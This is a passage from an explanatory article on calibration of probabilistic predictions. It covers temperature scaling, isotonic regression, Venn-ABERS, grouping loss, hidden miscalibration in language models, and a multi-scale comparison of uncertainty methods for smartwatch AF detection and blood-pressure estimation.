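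A method's error within groups is thus at least as large as its ECE, and can be larger. A method with an ECE of 0.25 would have to be worse than A at both scales, because its error within groups would be at least 0.25. A method with an ECE of 0.05, or even 0, could have a small or large error within groups.

The finer check has to compare patients who are in the same group and have the same stated probability. Otherwise, errors within a group can cancel out, as they did for the blood-pressure model that assigned its uncertainties at random.

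### How recalibration changes the stated probabilities

Developers often correct a trained model by recalibration, which adjusts its stated probabilities with held-out data. Temperature scaling is the simplest common method. It works on the raw scores z that a classifier computes for each class before softmax turns them into probabilities:

1. Divide every raw score by a number T, the temperature, and apply softmax as usual: pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).
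2. Find the T that gives the best log score on the held-out cases.
3. Use that T for every new case.

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class does too. For a 110-layer network that sorted small images into 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

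With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the stated probability by T. Method A needs no correction, so its T is 1. For method B, the best T is about 0.82, which changes 0.85 to 0.893 and 0.45 to 0.439. The ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.034 and the Brier score improves slightly, but the error for non-carriers grows from 0.05 to 0.061. Both of B's probabilities need to rise, but they lie on opposite sides of 0.5, and a single temperature moves both away from 0.5 or both towards it. Recalibration can therefore improve the overall figures while making one group's probabilities worse.

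Isotonic regression is more flexible. It finds the step function that fits the held-out outcomes with the smallest squared error, on the condition that the new probability never falls as the old one rises:

1. Sort the held-out cases by stated probability and write down each outcome as 1 or 0.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, replace both with their average.
3. Continue, averaging whole blocks where necessary, until the values never fall.

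If four held-out cases have stated probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0 and 1, isotonic regression averages the two middle outcomes because they are in the wrong order, which gives new probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With plenty of data, it would correct method B completely by changing 0.85 to 0.90 and 0.45 to 0.50.

With little data, isotonic regression can produce dangerously extreme probabilities. In the example with four cases, any new case with a stated probability above 0.8 gets a probability of 1 because of a single success. If the event then does not happen, the log score is infinite. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) reports an infinite average log score after isotonic regression for all six learning algorithms tested on a standard dataset, with 4,000 cases for training and 1,000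 for recalibration.

Venn-ABERS prediction reduces this problem by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new case. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced it because isotonic regression sometimes produced poorly calibrated probabilities. The steps are:

1. Add the new case to the held-out cases as if its outcome were 0, fit isotonic regression, and read off the new case's probability, p₀.
2. Do the same as if its outcome were 1, to get p₁.
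3. Report the interval from p₀ to p₁, or combine the two as p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

Suppose the new case has a stated probability of 0.9. If we assume its outcome is 0, the sorted outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the last four become 0.5, so p₀ is 0.5. If we assume its outcome is 1, p₁ is 1. The interval from 0.5 to 1 is wide because four cases are weak evidence. The combined probability is 0.67, whereas isotonic regression alone gives 1. Vovk and colleagues report that, on the dataset with 1,000 recalibration cases, Venn-ABERS had finite log scores for all six algorithms and consistently better Brier scores than isotonic regression.

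Vovk and colleagues also prove that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated if the cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The calibrated one is p₁ when the event happens and p₀ when it does not, so nobody knows in advance which to use. Combining them into one number loses the guarantee. The method originally applied only to yes-or-no events, but *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) extends it to quantities with no upper or lower limit.

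The Venn-ABERS guarantee is global. If the developers applied Venn-ABERS to method A with 1,000 held-out patients, 700 of whom the drug helped, every new patient would get an interval from 0.699 to 0.700. This narrow interval is wrong by 0.20 for both carriers and non-carriers, because its width reflects the amount of held-out data, not how much patients with the same stated probability differ.

All three methods compute new scores from the old scores alone, so a carrier and a non-carrier with the same score still have the same probability after recalibration. With three or more classes, temperature scaling uses the scores of all the classes, so two inputs that share only their highest probability can get different ones. At a temperature of 2, the highest of the probabilities 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01 becomes 0.52, while the highest of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 becomes 0.46. Inputs with identical scores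 for every class still get identical probabilities.

### Grouping loss

No such conversion can help method A. Its only score is 0.70, and replacing it with any other number between 0.50 and 0.90 leaves the average error within groups at 0.20. If the new number is 0.90, for example, the error is 0 for carriers and 0.40 for non-carriers.

Grouping loss measures the part of a model's error that comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, define it with three quantities. S is the stated probability, Q is the true probability given the input, and C is the average of Q among all cases with the same S. The expected Brier score is then the sum of three parts:

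E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The first part is the calibration loss, which is zero if the model is calibrated overall. The second is the grouping loss, the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score. The third is the irreducible loss, which remains even if the model states every true probability exactly. If carrier status is the only relevant difference between the patients, the two methods have these losses:

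| | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.1700 | 0.2100 |
| Method B | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.1700 | 0.1725 |

All of B's avoidable error is calibration loss, which a suitable recalibration can remove, while A's is all grouping loss. B is therefore the better starting point, even for a developer who cares only about ECE, because isotonic regression could lower its ECE to A's value of zero and still give the groups different predictions.

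The irreducible loss is the same for every method on the same patients, so comparing two methods' Brier scores shows which is closer, on average, to the true individual probabilities, even if nobody has recorded who the carriers are. The scores do not show how close either method is. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could be almost perfect on a task with a lot of inherent randomness, or poor on a task with very little.

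Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that a conversion based only on the score never lowers the grouping loss. If S′ is the new score, then

grouping loss of S′ = grouping loss of S + E[Var(C | S′)]

The last term is zero if the conversion gives different old scores different new values, as temperature scaling does when it divides the log-odds of a yes-or-no event. It is positive if the conversion merges scores with different event rates. For example, replacing both of B's probabilities with 0.70 would turn B into A and raise its grouping loss from 0 to 0.04. Isotonic regression gives one value to all the scores on a step, so with limited data it can merge scores in this way. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) likewise concludes that recalibration cannot restore information about the input that the score has already lost.

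The true probabilities are usually unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound for the grouping loss. They divide cases with similar scores into regions of similar inputs and measure how much the event rate varies between regions. This misses differences within a region, so dividing the regions further can raise the bound's true value but not lower it.

In the atrial fibrillation (AF) example, 500 recordings have a corrected probability of 0.7. When they are divided by age, the AF rate is 60% for younger patients and 80% for older patients, which gives a lower bound of 0.01. Dividing the older patients' recordings further into clean and distorted ones, with AF rates of 90% and 65%, raises the bound to 0.0175.

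With real data, chance also makes event rates differ between regions. If two regions contain ten cases each and the true rate is 0.7 in both, the uncorrected estimate is 0.0105 on average, about as large as the real effect of age in the AF example. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this noise. They also subtract the variation caused by binning slightly different scores together, and they use one half of the data to choose the regions and the other half to measure the event rates.

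Most of 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs had substantial grouping loss when tested on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The loss remained after recalibration with isotonic regression. One of the classifiers, ConvNeXt, was then well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. The Vision Transformer was slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt and had a lower estimated grouping loss.

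On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. Similarly, a language model that matched questions to topics showed clear grouping loss on five topics it had not seen in training, but no evidence of any on five that it had. Both results suggest that the problem is worse when the test data differ from the training data. But because the method gives only a lower bound, a result near zero does not prove that a model has no grouping loss. Luo and colleagues did find cancelling errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their formula for local calibration error does not correct for chance, which may explain part of the disagreement.

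### Hidden errors in language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for regions where language models are overconfident or underconfident, without naming any groups in advance. They estimate the average of Y − f near each input x:

δ(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) × (yᵢ − fᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

A negative δ means local overconfidence and a positive one means local underconfidence. As in the local calibration error, the kernel K gives closer inputs more weight, but here a second, small network learns the map that determines which inputs are close. This network is trained to make δ² large on average, so it tends to place inputs with similar errors together and to separate overconfident regions from underconfident ones.

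Such a network could make calibration look worse than it is by isolating every case, since the average for a single case is its own error, which is never zero unless the model was certain and right. To prevent this, training includes a penalty for neighbourhoods with too few cases, and the final results come from separate test data. In a simulation with three clusters of inputs, the model was overconfident on one, calibrated on another and underconfident on the third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the estimated δ had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

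Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 12 language models on four datasets, for a total of 48 model–dataset pairs. Three datasets contain multiple-choice questions, and the fourth asks which of two responses a person preferred. For each pair, they defined the overconfident region as all test cases with an estimated δ below −0.05 and the underconfident region as all those with an estimated δ above 0.05. They compared the calibration error of the worse region with that of the whole test set, using a version of ECE that smooths over confidence instead of binning it.

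In 18 of the 48 pairs, the error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and this region contained 41% of the test cases on average. The difference varied widely, from 0.132 (95% interval 0.116 to 0.148) for Qwen3-8B on the preference data to 0.002 for Gemma-3-12B on medical questions.

A flexible search can find bad regions by chance. To check for this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training and validation labels 20 times for six pairs and repeated the whole search each time. The real differences ranged from 0.049 to 0.135, and the average for shuffled labels was lower in every pair. For one pair, though, the shuffled average was 0.063, so a difference of 0.06 is weak evidence on its own for the pairs they did not test this way.

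A region can also be badly calibrated without errors cancelling among cases with the same confidence. If a model is overconfident only when its confidence is high, the inputs where it is most confident will form a bad region, which isotonic regression could correct. Comparing recalibration methods gives better evidence that confidence alone does not account for all of the errors. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression reduced the error over all the test cases, but their effects varied between regions, and they often made calibration worse where it had been good. A correction that used the estimated δ reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without harming the rest. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was greater for models whose δ varied more.

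The experiment used relatively small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters and no further training as chat assistants. In several model families, δ varied more in larger models, so increasing model size alone may not solve the problem.

### A correction that helps in one condition and harms in three

Recalibration can also have opposite effects in different conditions. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) divided one dataset into four conditions and measured how temperature scaling and isotonic regression changed the Brier score in each, where a negative change is an improvement.

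| Condition | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | −0.0002 | +0.0267 |
| C2 | −0.0030 | +0.0558 |
| C3 | −0.0052 | −0.0037 |
| C4 | −0.0074 | +0.0405 |

Isotonic regression improved the score in C3 and worsened it in the others. Virdee reports that an initial analysis of the pooled data hid these opposite effects and made isotonic regression look harmless.

The evidence is weak. Virdee does not name the dataset, explain what the four conditions are, or give the pooled result or confidence intervals for the Brier changes. If the conditions were the same size, the average change for isotonic regression would be +0.030, which is clearly harmful. For the pooled change to be near zero, C3 would have to contain about 90% of the cases. The results show an effect that changes sign across conditions, but the ranking of the two methods does not reverse, because temperature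 scaling has the better Brier change in all four.

### A reversal between two language models

The life-table test from Michael and colleagues, in which language models guess a person's age at death, gives a real example of a ranking that appears to reverse. The inputs, including the allowed margin of error, determine how hard each question is, so the questions can be grouped by difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess succeeds, and fitted a line to show how each model's overconfidence changed with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence is the same on easy and hard questions, while a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty.

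| Model | Average confidence minus average accuracy | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.192 |

GPT-4o has a lower ECE than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its overconfidence depends about three times as strongly on difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash resembles method B. Its ECE equals its average overconfidence, so it is overconfident at almost every level of confidence. GPT-4o is closer to method A, with calibration errors that partly cancel.

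Judging roughly from the fitted lines, GPT-4o's confidence would be about 0.34 too high on questions where the best guess has a 10% chance of success, and about 0.15 too low where it has a 90% chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence would be about 0.19 and 0.03 too high on the same two kinds of question. Over equal numbers of each, the average size of the error would be about 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though GPT-4o has the lower ECE.

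The slopes varied widely among the 11 models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was almost the same however hard the question was. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average slope of 0.168, compared with 0.732 for the six chat models. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Even among the reasoning models, the ranking depended on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE, at 0.025, but DeepSeek-R1 had the flattest slope, at 0.053. When Bench and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on pulse recordings, their results similarly depended on the scale of assessment.

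## What happened when eight uncertainty methods were compared at several scales?

Bench and colleagues tested eight methods for producing or correcting predictive uncertainty in networks that read optical pulse signals. Which method looked best depended on the task, the measure and the scale of assessment. They released a preprint in October 2025 and published a later version in the journal *Machine Learning: Health* in March 2026. The later version has the same main results and adds an explanation based on class imbalance and a summary of preferred methods.

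### Signals, networks and methods

Bench and colleagues trained networks on optical pulse signals, which many smartwatches record. One task was to decide whether a 25-second wrist recording shows atrial fibrillation (AF). The other was to estimate blood pressure from 10-second recordings of surgical patients, whose true pressure was measured by a sensor inside an artery. They repeated both tasks with a small network (a version of AlexNet adapted to signals) and a larger one (xresnet1d50).

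Four of the methods produce uncertainties:

- The point-estimate baseline is a single network with one best-fitting set of weights, trained to output its own uncertainty.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network 50 times on the same recording, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and combines the results.
- A deep ensemble combines the outputs of five networks that started training from different random weights.
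- Quantile regression, which applies only to blood pressure, trains a network to predict the values that the true pressure should fall below with chosen probabilities.

The other four methods use held-out data to correct a model's existing uncertainties. They are temperature scaling, isotonic regression, Venn-ABERS prediction (for AF only) and conformal prediction (for blood pressure only). Conformal prediction widens or narrows a model's intervals until they contain the intended share of held-out outcomes.

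For blood pressure, dropout and ensembles combine their outputs with this formula:

total variance = average of the stated variances + variance of the predictions

Suppose five networks predict 116, 118, 120, 122 and 124 mmHg, and each outputs a variance of 100. The variance between the five predictions is 8, and adding it to 100 gives a total variance of 108, or a standard deviation of 10.4 mmHg. The variances the networks output represent aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that would remain with any amount of training data. Disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model could reduce.

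Quantile regression gets its intervals from an uneven penalty. If the network predicts ŷ for the level ν and the true pressure is y, the penalty is

max[ν(y − ŷ), (ν − 1)(y − ŷ)]

At ν = 0.9772, a prediction 10 mmHg too low adds 9.77 to the loss, while one 10 mmHg too high adds 0.23. The network therefore learns to predict a value that about 97.7% of outcomes fall below. Bench and colleagues used five levels, which match the points 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the centre of a Gaussian. The inner pair gives a "one-sigma" interval that should contain 68.3% of outcomes, and the outer pair gives a "two-sigma" interval that should contain 95.4%.

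### Detecting atrial fibrillation

Bench and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) for all test recordings together, and then separately for recordings without and with AF. These are the results for the larger network:

| Method | Overall ECE | ECE, non-AF | ECE, AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble + isotonic regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.264 |
| Dropout + isotonic regression | 0.055 | 0.207 | 0.288 |
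| Venn-ABERS | 0.055 | 0.209 | 0.247 |
| Ensemble | 0.074 | 0.013 | 0.186 |
| Ensemble + temperature scaling | 0.075 | 0.127 | 0.083 |
| Dropout + temperature scaling | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.116 |
| Dropout | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.139 |
| Point-estimate baseline | 0.098 | 0.042 | 0.193 |

The ensemble with isotonic regression has the lowest overall ECE, but the plain ensemble has a lower ECE in both classes. The three methods with the lowest overall ECE also have the three highest ECEs in each class. The same is true of the smaller network, where dropout with isotonic regression has the lowest overall ECE (0.048) but an ECE of 0.229 for non-AF recordings and 0.338 for AF recordings.

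The ensemble with isotonic regression has calibration errors that cancel between the classes. It classified 95% of the non-AF recordings correctly but only 46% of the AF recordings. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so the model must be overconfident on AF recordings on average. For non-AF recordings, confidence can exceed the accuracy of 0.95 by at most 0.05, so most of their ECE of 0.182 must come from underconfidence. The average of the two class ECEs, weighted by the number of recordings, is 0.213, more than four times the overall ECE. For the plain ensemble, the weighted average is 0.078, barely above its overall ECE of 0.074, so little cancels.

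Temperature scaling left the ensemble's overall ECE almost unchanged, but it lowered the ECE for AF recordings from 0.186 to 0.083 and raised the ECE for non-AF recordings from 0.013 to 0.127.

Bench and colleagues conclude that the methods favour reliability across the whole test set and are biased towards the larger class. They argue that a clinic may be better off using a method with a worse overall ECE but more reliable uncertainties for each class. The later version adds two reasons for the bias. The larger class contributes more examples during training, so it has more influence on the network's weights. It also has more influence on recalibration, which fits its correction to all the held-out cases at once.

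Class imbalance can explain only part of the result. Non-AF recordings make up 62% of the test set, yet isotonic regression raised the ensemble's ECE for this class from 0.013 to 0.182. A simple bias towards the larger class should have lowered that error.

The log scores are another reason not to judge isotonic regression by the class ECEs alone. For the ensemble, isotonic regression improved the log score from 0.973 to 0.682 overall and from 1.977 to 1.012 for AF recordings, even though the ECE for AF recordings became worse. It is also unclear whether an ECE calculated separately for each true class measures calibration at all, since the true class is unknown when the model makes its prediction.

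Some disagreements between measures have nothing to do with scale. The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) compares a model's error rate with its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. Isotonic regression raised the ensemble's UCE from 0.054 to 0.129. Bench and colleagues attribute this increase to the measure itself, because entropy and error rate are different quantities. If a model is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, its error rate is 0.10 and its entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.47. The UCE for two classes halves the entropy to 0.23, so this perfectly calibrated model gets an error of 0.13.

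The variation calibration error avoids this problem by comparing the stated entropy with the entropy of the observed results. It fell from 0.234 to 0.090 when isotonic regression corrected the ensemble, in agreement with the overall ECE.

### Blood pressure in patients the model has seen

Bench and colleagues divided the blood-pressure data in two ways. In the first, all 1,293 patients contributed recordings to the training, recalibration and test data, so the networks had been trained on other recordings from every test patient. The results below are for the smaller network with this split, predicting systolic pressure, the peak pressure in each heartbeat. The coverage percentages are converted from the published ratios of actual to intended coverage.

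| Method | Coverage calibration error (CCE) | ENCE | Coverage of one-sigma intervals (target 68.3%) | Coverage of two-sigma intervals (target 95.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.001 | 0.085 | 66.4% | 93.8% |
| Ensemble | 0.003 | 0.025 | 70.0% | 95.6% |
| Two-sigma quantile regression + temperature scaling | 0.020 | 0.017 | 68.9% | 95.6% |
| Two-sigma quantile regression + isotonic regression | 0.001 | 0.016 | 69.8% | 95.6% |

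Dropout has a much lower CCE than temperature-scaled quantile regression, but its ENCE is five times as high. Bench and colleagues take such reversals as evidence that the best method depends on the scale of assessment, because CCE pools all recordings while ENCE groups those with similar predicted uncertainty.

The CCE squares differences between probabilities, while the ENCE averages relative differences between predicted and actual error sizes, so a CCE of 0.020 is not comparable with an ENCE of 0.017. Squaring also makes small gaps smaller, so a level that should contain 50% of outcomes but contains 53% adds only 0.0009 to the CCE.

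The coverage columns suggest that the difference in kind matters more here. They pool all recordings, as the CCE does, yet temperature-scaled quantile regression scores better than dropout in them. An interval can have the right coverage but sit too high or too low, with too many outcomes beyond one end and too few beyond the other. Interval coverage doesn't detect this, but the CCE does because it measures the share of outcomes below each stated value.

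Such a shift would also explain why isotonic regression corrected two-sigma quantile regression better than temperature scaling did. Temperature scaling changes only the width of the predicted distribution, and it reduced the CCE from 0.023 to 0.020. Isotonic regression can also move the centre, and it reduced the CCE to 0.001.

Quantile regression with isotonic regression has the lowest ENCE in the table and ties for the lowest CCE, so a developer would not have to choose between the two measures in this case. The choice is harder with the larger network:

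| Method | Average error (mmHg) | Continuous ranked probability score | CCE | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 8.38 | 5.99 | 0.008 | 0.062 |
| Ensemble + isotonic regression | 8.62 | 6.16 | 0.002 | 0.084 |
| One-sigma quantile regression + temperature scaling | 9.38 | 6.71 | 0.005 | 0.027 |

Each method is best, or ties for best, on at least one measure. Dropout has the most accurate predictions and the best continuous ranked probability score, a proper score. Temperature-scaled quantile regression has the lowest ENCE, but its average error is 12% larger than dropout's. In their summary, Bench and colleagues prefer temperature-scaled quantile regression for balanced calibration of systolic and diastolic pressure (the lowest pressure between beats), and call its accuracy reasonable.

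To look at a still finer scale, they plotted the error of every prediction against its stated uncertainty. Because the errors varied widely, they concluded that none of the methods was reliable at a small scale. The plots are weak evidence for this, because errors also vary widely when the stated uncertainties are correct. For example, if a model correctly states a standard deviation of 10 mmHg for 100 recordings and the errors are Gaussian, about 8 of the errors will be smaller than 1 mmHg and about 5 will be larger than 20 mmHg.

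None of the blood-pressure measures, including ENCE, groups patients by age, signal quality or any other feature. The study therefore shows that rankings change between measures that pool cases differently, but not which method is best calibrated among similar patients.

### Blood pressure in new patients

The second way of dividing the data put each patient in only one set. The networks trained on 1,158 patients, the corrections used 45 others, and the test data came from another 144. This is closer to how a wearable device would work for a new owner, and it makes prediction much harder. The best systolic predictions were off by 12.32 mmHg on average, compared with 14.87 mmHg for always predicting the median pressure from the training data.

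Corrections that had worked for familiar patients now made calibration worse. The table shows the coverage of one-sigma intervals for systolic pressure with the larger network, before and after each correction. The target is 68.3%.

| Method and correction | Familiar patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, conformal prediction | 65.5% → 68.3% | 64.9% → 58.9% |
| Quantile regression, conformal prediction | 65.2% → 67.0% | 64.9% → 60.8% |
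| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 75.6% → 70.4% | 68.3% → 63.5% |
| Ensemble, isotonic regression | 75.6% → 71.5% | 68.3% → 63.6% |

Every correction brought coverage closer to the target for familiar patients and moved it further away for new ones. Temperature scaling also raised the ensemble's ENCE from 0.041 to 0.107. The corrections did less harm to wide intervals. Conformal prediction left the two-sigma systolic intervals of both the baseline and quantile regression within one percentage point of their target.

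The result surprised Bench and colleagues because conformal prediction guarantees average coverage if the recalibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping cases between the two sets would not change the probability of the data. They suspect that the cases were not exchangeable or that they applied the corrections incorrectly, and they draw no firm conclusion about which method is best for new patients.

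Exchangeability is doubtful because the 16,200 recordings in the recalibration set come from only 45 people, about 360 each. Recordings from the same person resemble one another, so replacing one with a recording from a test patient would change the data in a recognisable way.

The results also suggest that differences between the patient groups reduced coverage. Conformal prediction, temperature scaling and isotonic regression work differently, yet all three lowered one-sigma coverage on both networks, which a coding mistake in one of them would not explain. If the 45 recalibration patients happened to be easier to predict than the 144 test patients, any correction fitted to them would make the intervals too narrow. The published results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

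For familiar patients, recordings from the same people appear in both sets, so the sets are much more alike. The corrections therefore work best in the setting that is least like a new user starting to use a device. A company that tested its recalibration only on familiar patients could get almost perfect coverage and still sell a device whose intervals are too narrow for new users.

### How strong the evidence is

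The AF results are based on a test set of 15,377 recordings from only 24 people. The 5 people without AF supplied 9,580 of the recordings, about 1,900 each. Bench and colleagues had replaced the dataset's original split, which had exaggerated performance, with one that kept each person in a single part and gave every part a similar share of AF recordings. The new split did not balance the number of people.

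The number of people tested limits the precision of the results. Suppose a model's accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average over five people then has a standard error of 0.10 / √5 = 0.045, however many recordings each person provides. Treating the 9,580 recordings as independent, with an accuracy of 0.88, would instead give a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 9,580) = 0.003. Testing every method on the same people removes some of this uncertainty from the comparison, but a method that works well for these five people may not work well for others.

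Class-specific ECEs after isotonic regression are high with both networks, and with both dropout and ensembles, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, all of these models were tested on the same participants, and their agreement is not evidence that the pattern would appear in other people.

The smaller differences are harder to trust. To choose the best method for AF, Bench and colleagues averaged the ECEs of the two classes. For the larger network the averages are:

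| Method | Average of the two class ECEs |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.0995 |
| Ensemble | 0.0995 |
| Dropout + temperature scaling | 0.1030 |
| Ensemble + temperature scaling | 0.1050 |
| Point-estimate baseline | 0.1175 |

The paper names the plain ensemble and the temperature-scaled ensemble as the best methods. But in its published figures, plain dropout ties with the plain ensemble, and temperature-scaled dropout is slightly better than the temperature-scaled ensemble.

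They report checking statistical significance by bootstrapping, which draws many new test sets at random from the original, with repeats, and recalculates the result for each. They do not specify whether they drew people or recordings. Drawing recordings would treat the roughly 1,900 recordings from one person as independent and make small differences look far more certain than they are. Drawing people would be sounder, but with five people in the non-AF group it would still give only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

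The text also doesn't match the tables for non-AF recordings. According to the text, dropout on the larger network was best by nearly every calibration measure, with UCE as the exception. In the table, dropout is better only on UCE, and the ensemble is better on every other calibration measure, including ECE (0.013 against 0.060). The journal version repeats the error. Its summary also takes its preferred AF methods from the smaller network, choosing temperature-scaled dropout for balance between the classes. That method's ECE averages 0.1265 across the two classes, higher than for any of the five methods in the table above. Bench and colleagues warn readers not to treat the summary as a recommendation.

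The researchers tested only one version of each method, so their ranking applies only to those versions. The dropout rate was 5% for the larger network and 20% for the smaller one, and every ensemble had five members. They note that a higher dropout rate could have made the difference between dropout and ensembles clearer, and that choosing fairly between methods would require searching over such settings.

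Searching would take time, especially for dropout. QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026) contains a version of the study prepared for the European measurement project behind it. In that version, dropout on the smaller network took 9.4 seconds on a single processor core to process one 10-second blood-pressure recording. The baseline took 0.16 seconds, so five networks run one after another would take about 0.8 seconds. The same project produced the practice guide by Harris and colleagues.

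The blood-pressure comparison has a further weakness. ENCE is calculated from a mean and a variance, but quantile regression and conformal prediction give intervals, so Bench and colleagues converted each interval by assuming a Gaussian distribution. For example, a two-sigma interval from 100 to 140 mmHg becomes a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10. If the one-sigma interval for the same patient runs from 108 to 124, it becomes a mean of 116 and a standard deviation of 8. The same prediction then has two different standard deviations, and at least one of them must be wrong.

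With the larger network and familiar patients, temperature-scaled quantile regression has a systolic ENCE of 0.027 when the conversion uses one-sigma intervals and 0.052 when it uses two-sigma intervals. Bench and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian assumption fails for large errors. Part of the difference between quantile regression and the other methods may therefore come from the conversion.

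### Similar reversals in other comparisons

Reversals of this kind are not limited to pulse signals, as Nixon and colleagues' results for histogram binning on ImageNet photographs showed.

*Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026) also shows a reversal, in blood-pressure models tested on data from other sources. It compares models trained to output a variance with each prediction to models trained only to reduce the squared error, whose uncertainty comes entirely from disagreement between predictions.

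The comparison uses the Winkler score, which rates an interval by its width and adds a penalty when the outcome falls outside:

score = width + (2 / α) × distance outside the interval

Here α is the share of outcomes that the interval is meant to miss. Lower scores are better. For a one-sigma interval, each mmHg outside costs about 6, and for a two-sigma interval it costs about 44. The sizes of the two published scores match these two intervals. The results for systolic pressure include the following:

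| Test data | Training | Average error (mmHg) | Stated uncertainty (mmHg) | One-sigma score | Two-sigma score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patients, same source | With variance | 12.33 | 11.59 | 49.06 | 88.57 |
| New patients, same source | Squared error only | 12.18 | 3.02 | 65.48 | 329.28 |
| Outside dataset (PPGBP) | With variance | 16.83 | 16.90 | 68.52 | 130.67 |
| Outside dataset (PPGBP) | Squared error only | 17.13 | 25.20 | 71.88 | 126.26 |

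For new patients from the same source, training on squared error alone gives slightly more accurate predictions but far worse intervals. The stated uncertainty, 3.02 mmHg, is only a quarter of the average error, so many outcomes fall well outside the intervals and incur the penalty.

On the outside dataset, models trained with a variance score better on one-sigma intervals, while models trained on squared error alone score better on two-sigma intervals. Disagreement between predictions rose sharply on the unfamiliar data, which made the squared-error models' intervals much wider. The added width worsens their one-sigma score more than the avoided misses improve it, but it helps at two sigma, where a miss is penalized seven times as heavily. Both scores pool every case in the dataset, so the ranking reverses without any change in the scale of assessment.

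## Should a probability be judged separately for each true class?

Bench and colleagues use true-class stratification for their atrial fibrillation (AF) results, computing a calibration measure separately for the cases that turn out to belong to each class. This practice is sound for error rates but misleading for calibration, because it can make a perfectly calibrated forecast look worse than an exaggerated one.

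### The case for separating the classes

Errors about ill and healthy people have different consequences. A doctor who misses atrial fibrillation (AF) may leave a patient at risk of a stroke, while a false alarm may lead only to another test. Medical researchers therefore report a test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it correctly identifies as ill, separately from its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy.

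An overall average can also hide failure on the rarer class. Suppose 2% of people have a disease and a model gives everyone a probability of 0 of having it. The model predicts "healthy" with confidence 1 and is right 98% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.02, even though it misses every ill person.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) recounts a similar argument by Wallace and Dahabreh, who showed that when one class is much rarer than the other, models underestimate the rarer class's probability even if overall calibration looks good. They proposed the stratified Brier score, which averages the squared error separately for positive and negative cases, by analogy with sensitivity and specificity.

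Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) reach a similar conclusion using ECE in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*. They tested models that predict 25 clinical conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. One model, MedFuse, had an average ECE of 0.021 overall, but 0.492 among patients who had the condition in question and 0.089 among those who did not. They conclude that the low overall figure conceals severe miscalibration for the rarer class. This worries them because a hospital might let a model handle the cases it is confident about and refer the rest to a doctor, and the model would not refer patients whose condition it confidently missed.

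### The forecaster's dilemma

Forecasting researchers have long known of a problem with using what happened afterwards to choose which forecasts to judge. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the public mostly examines forecasts after a disaster. If forecasters know they will be judged only then, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. One of their examples is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official in 2012 for failing to warn the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

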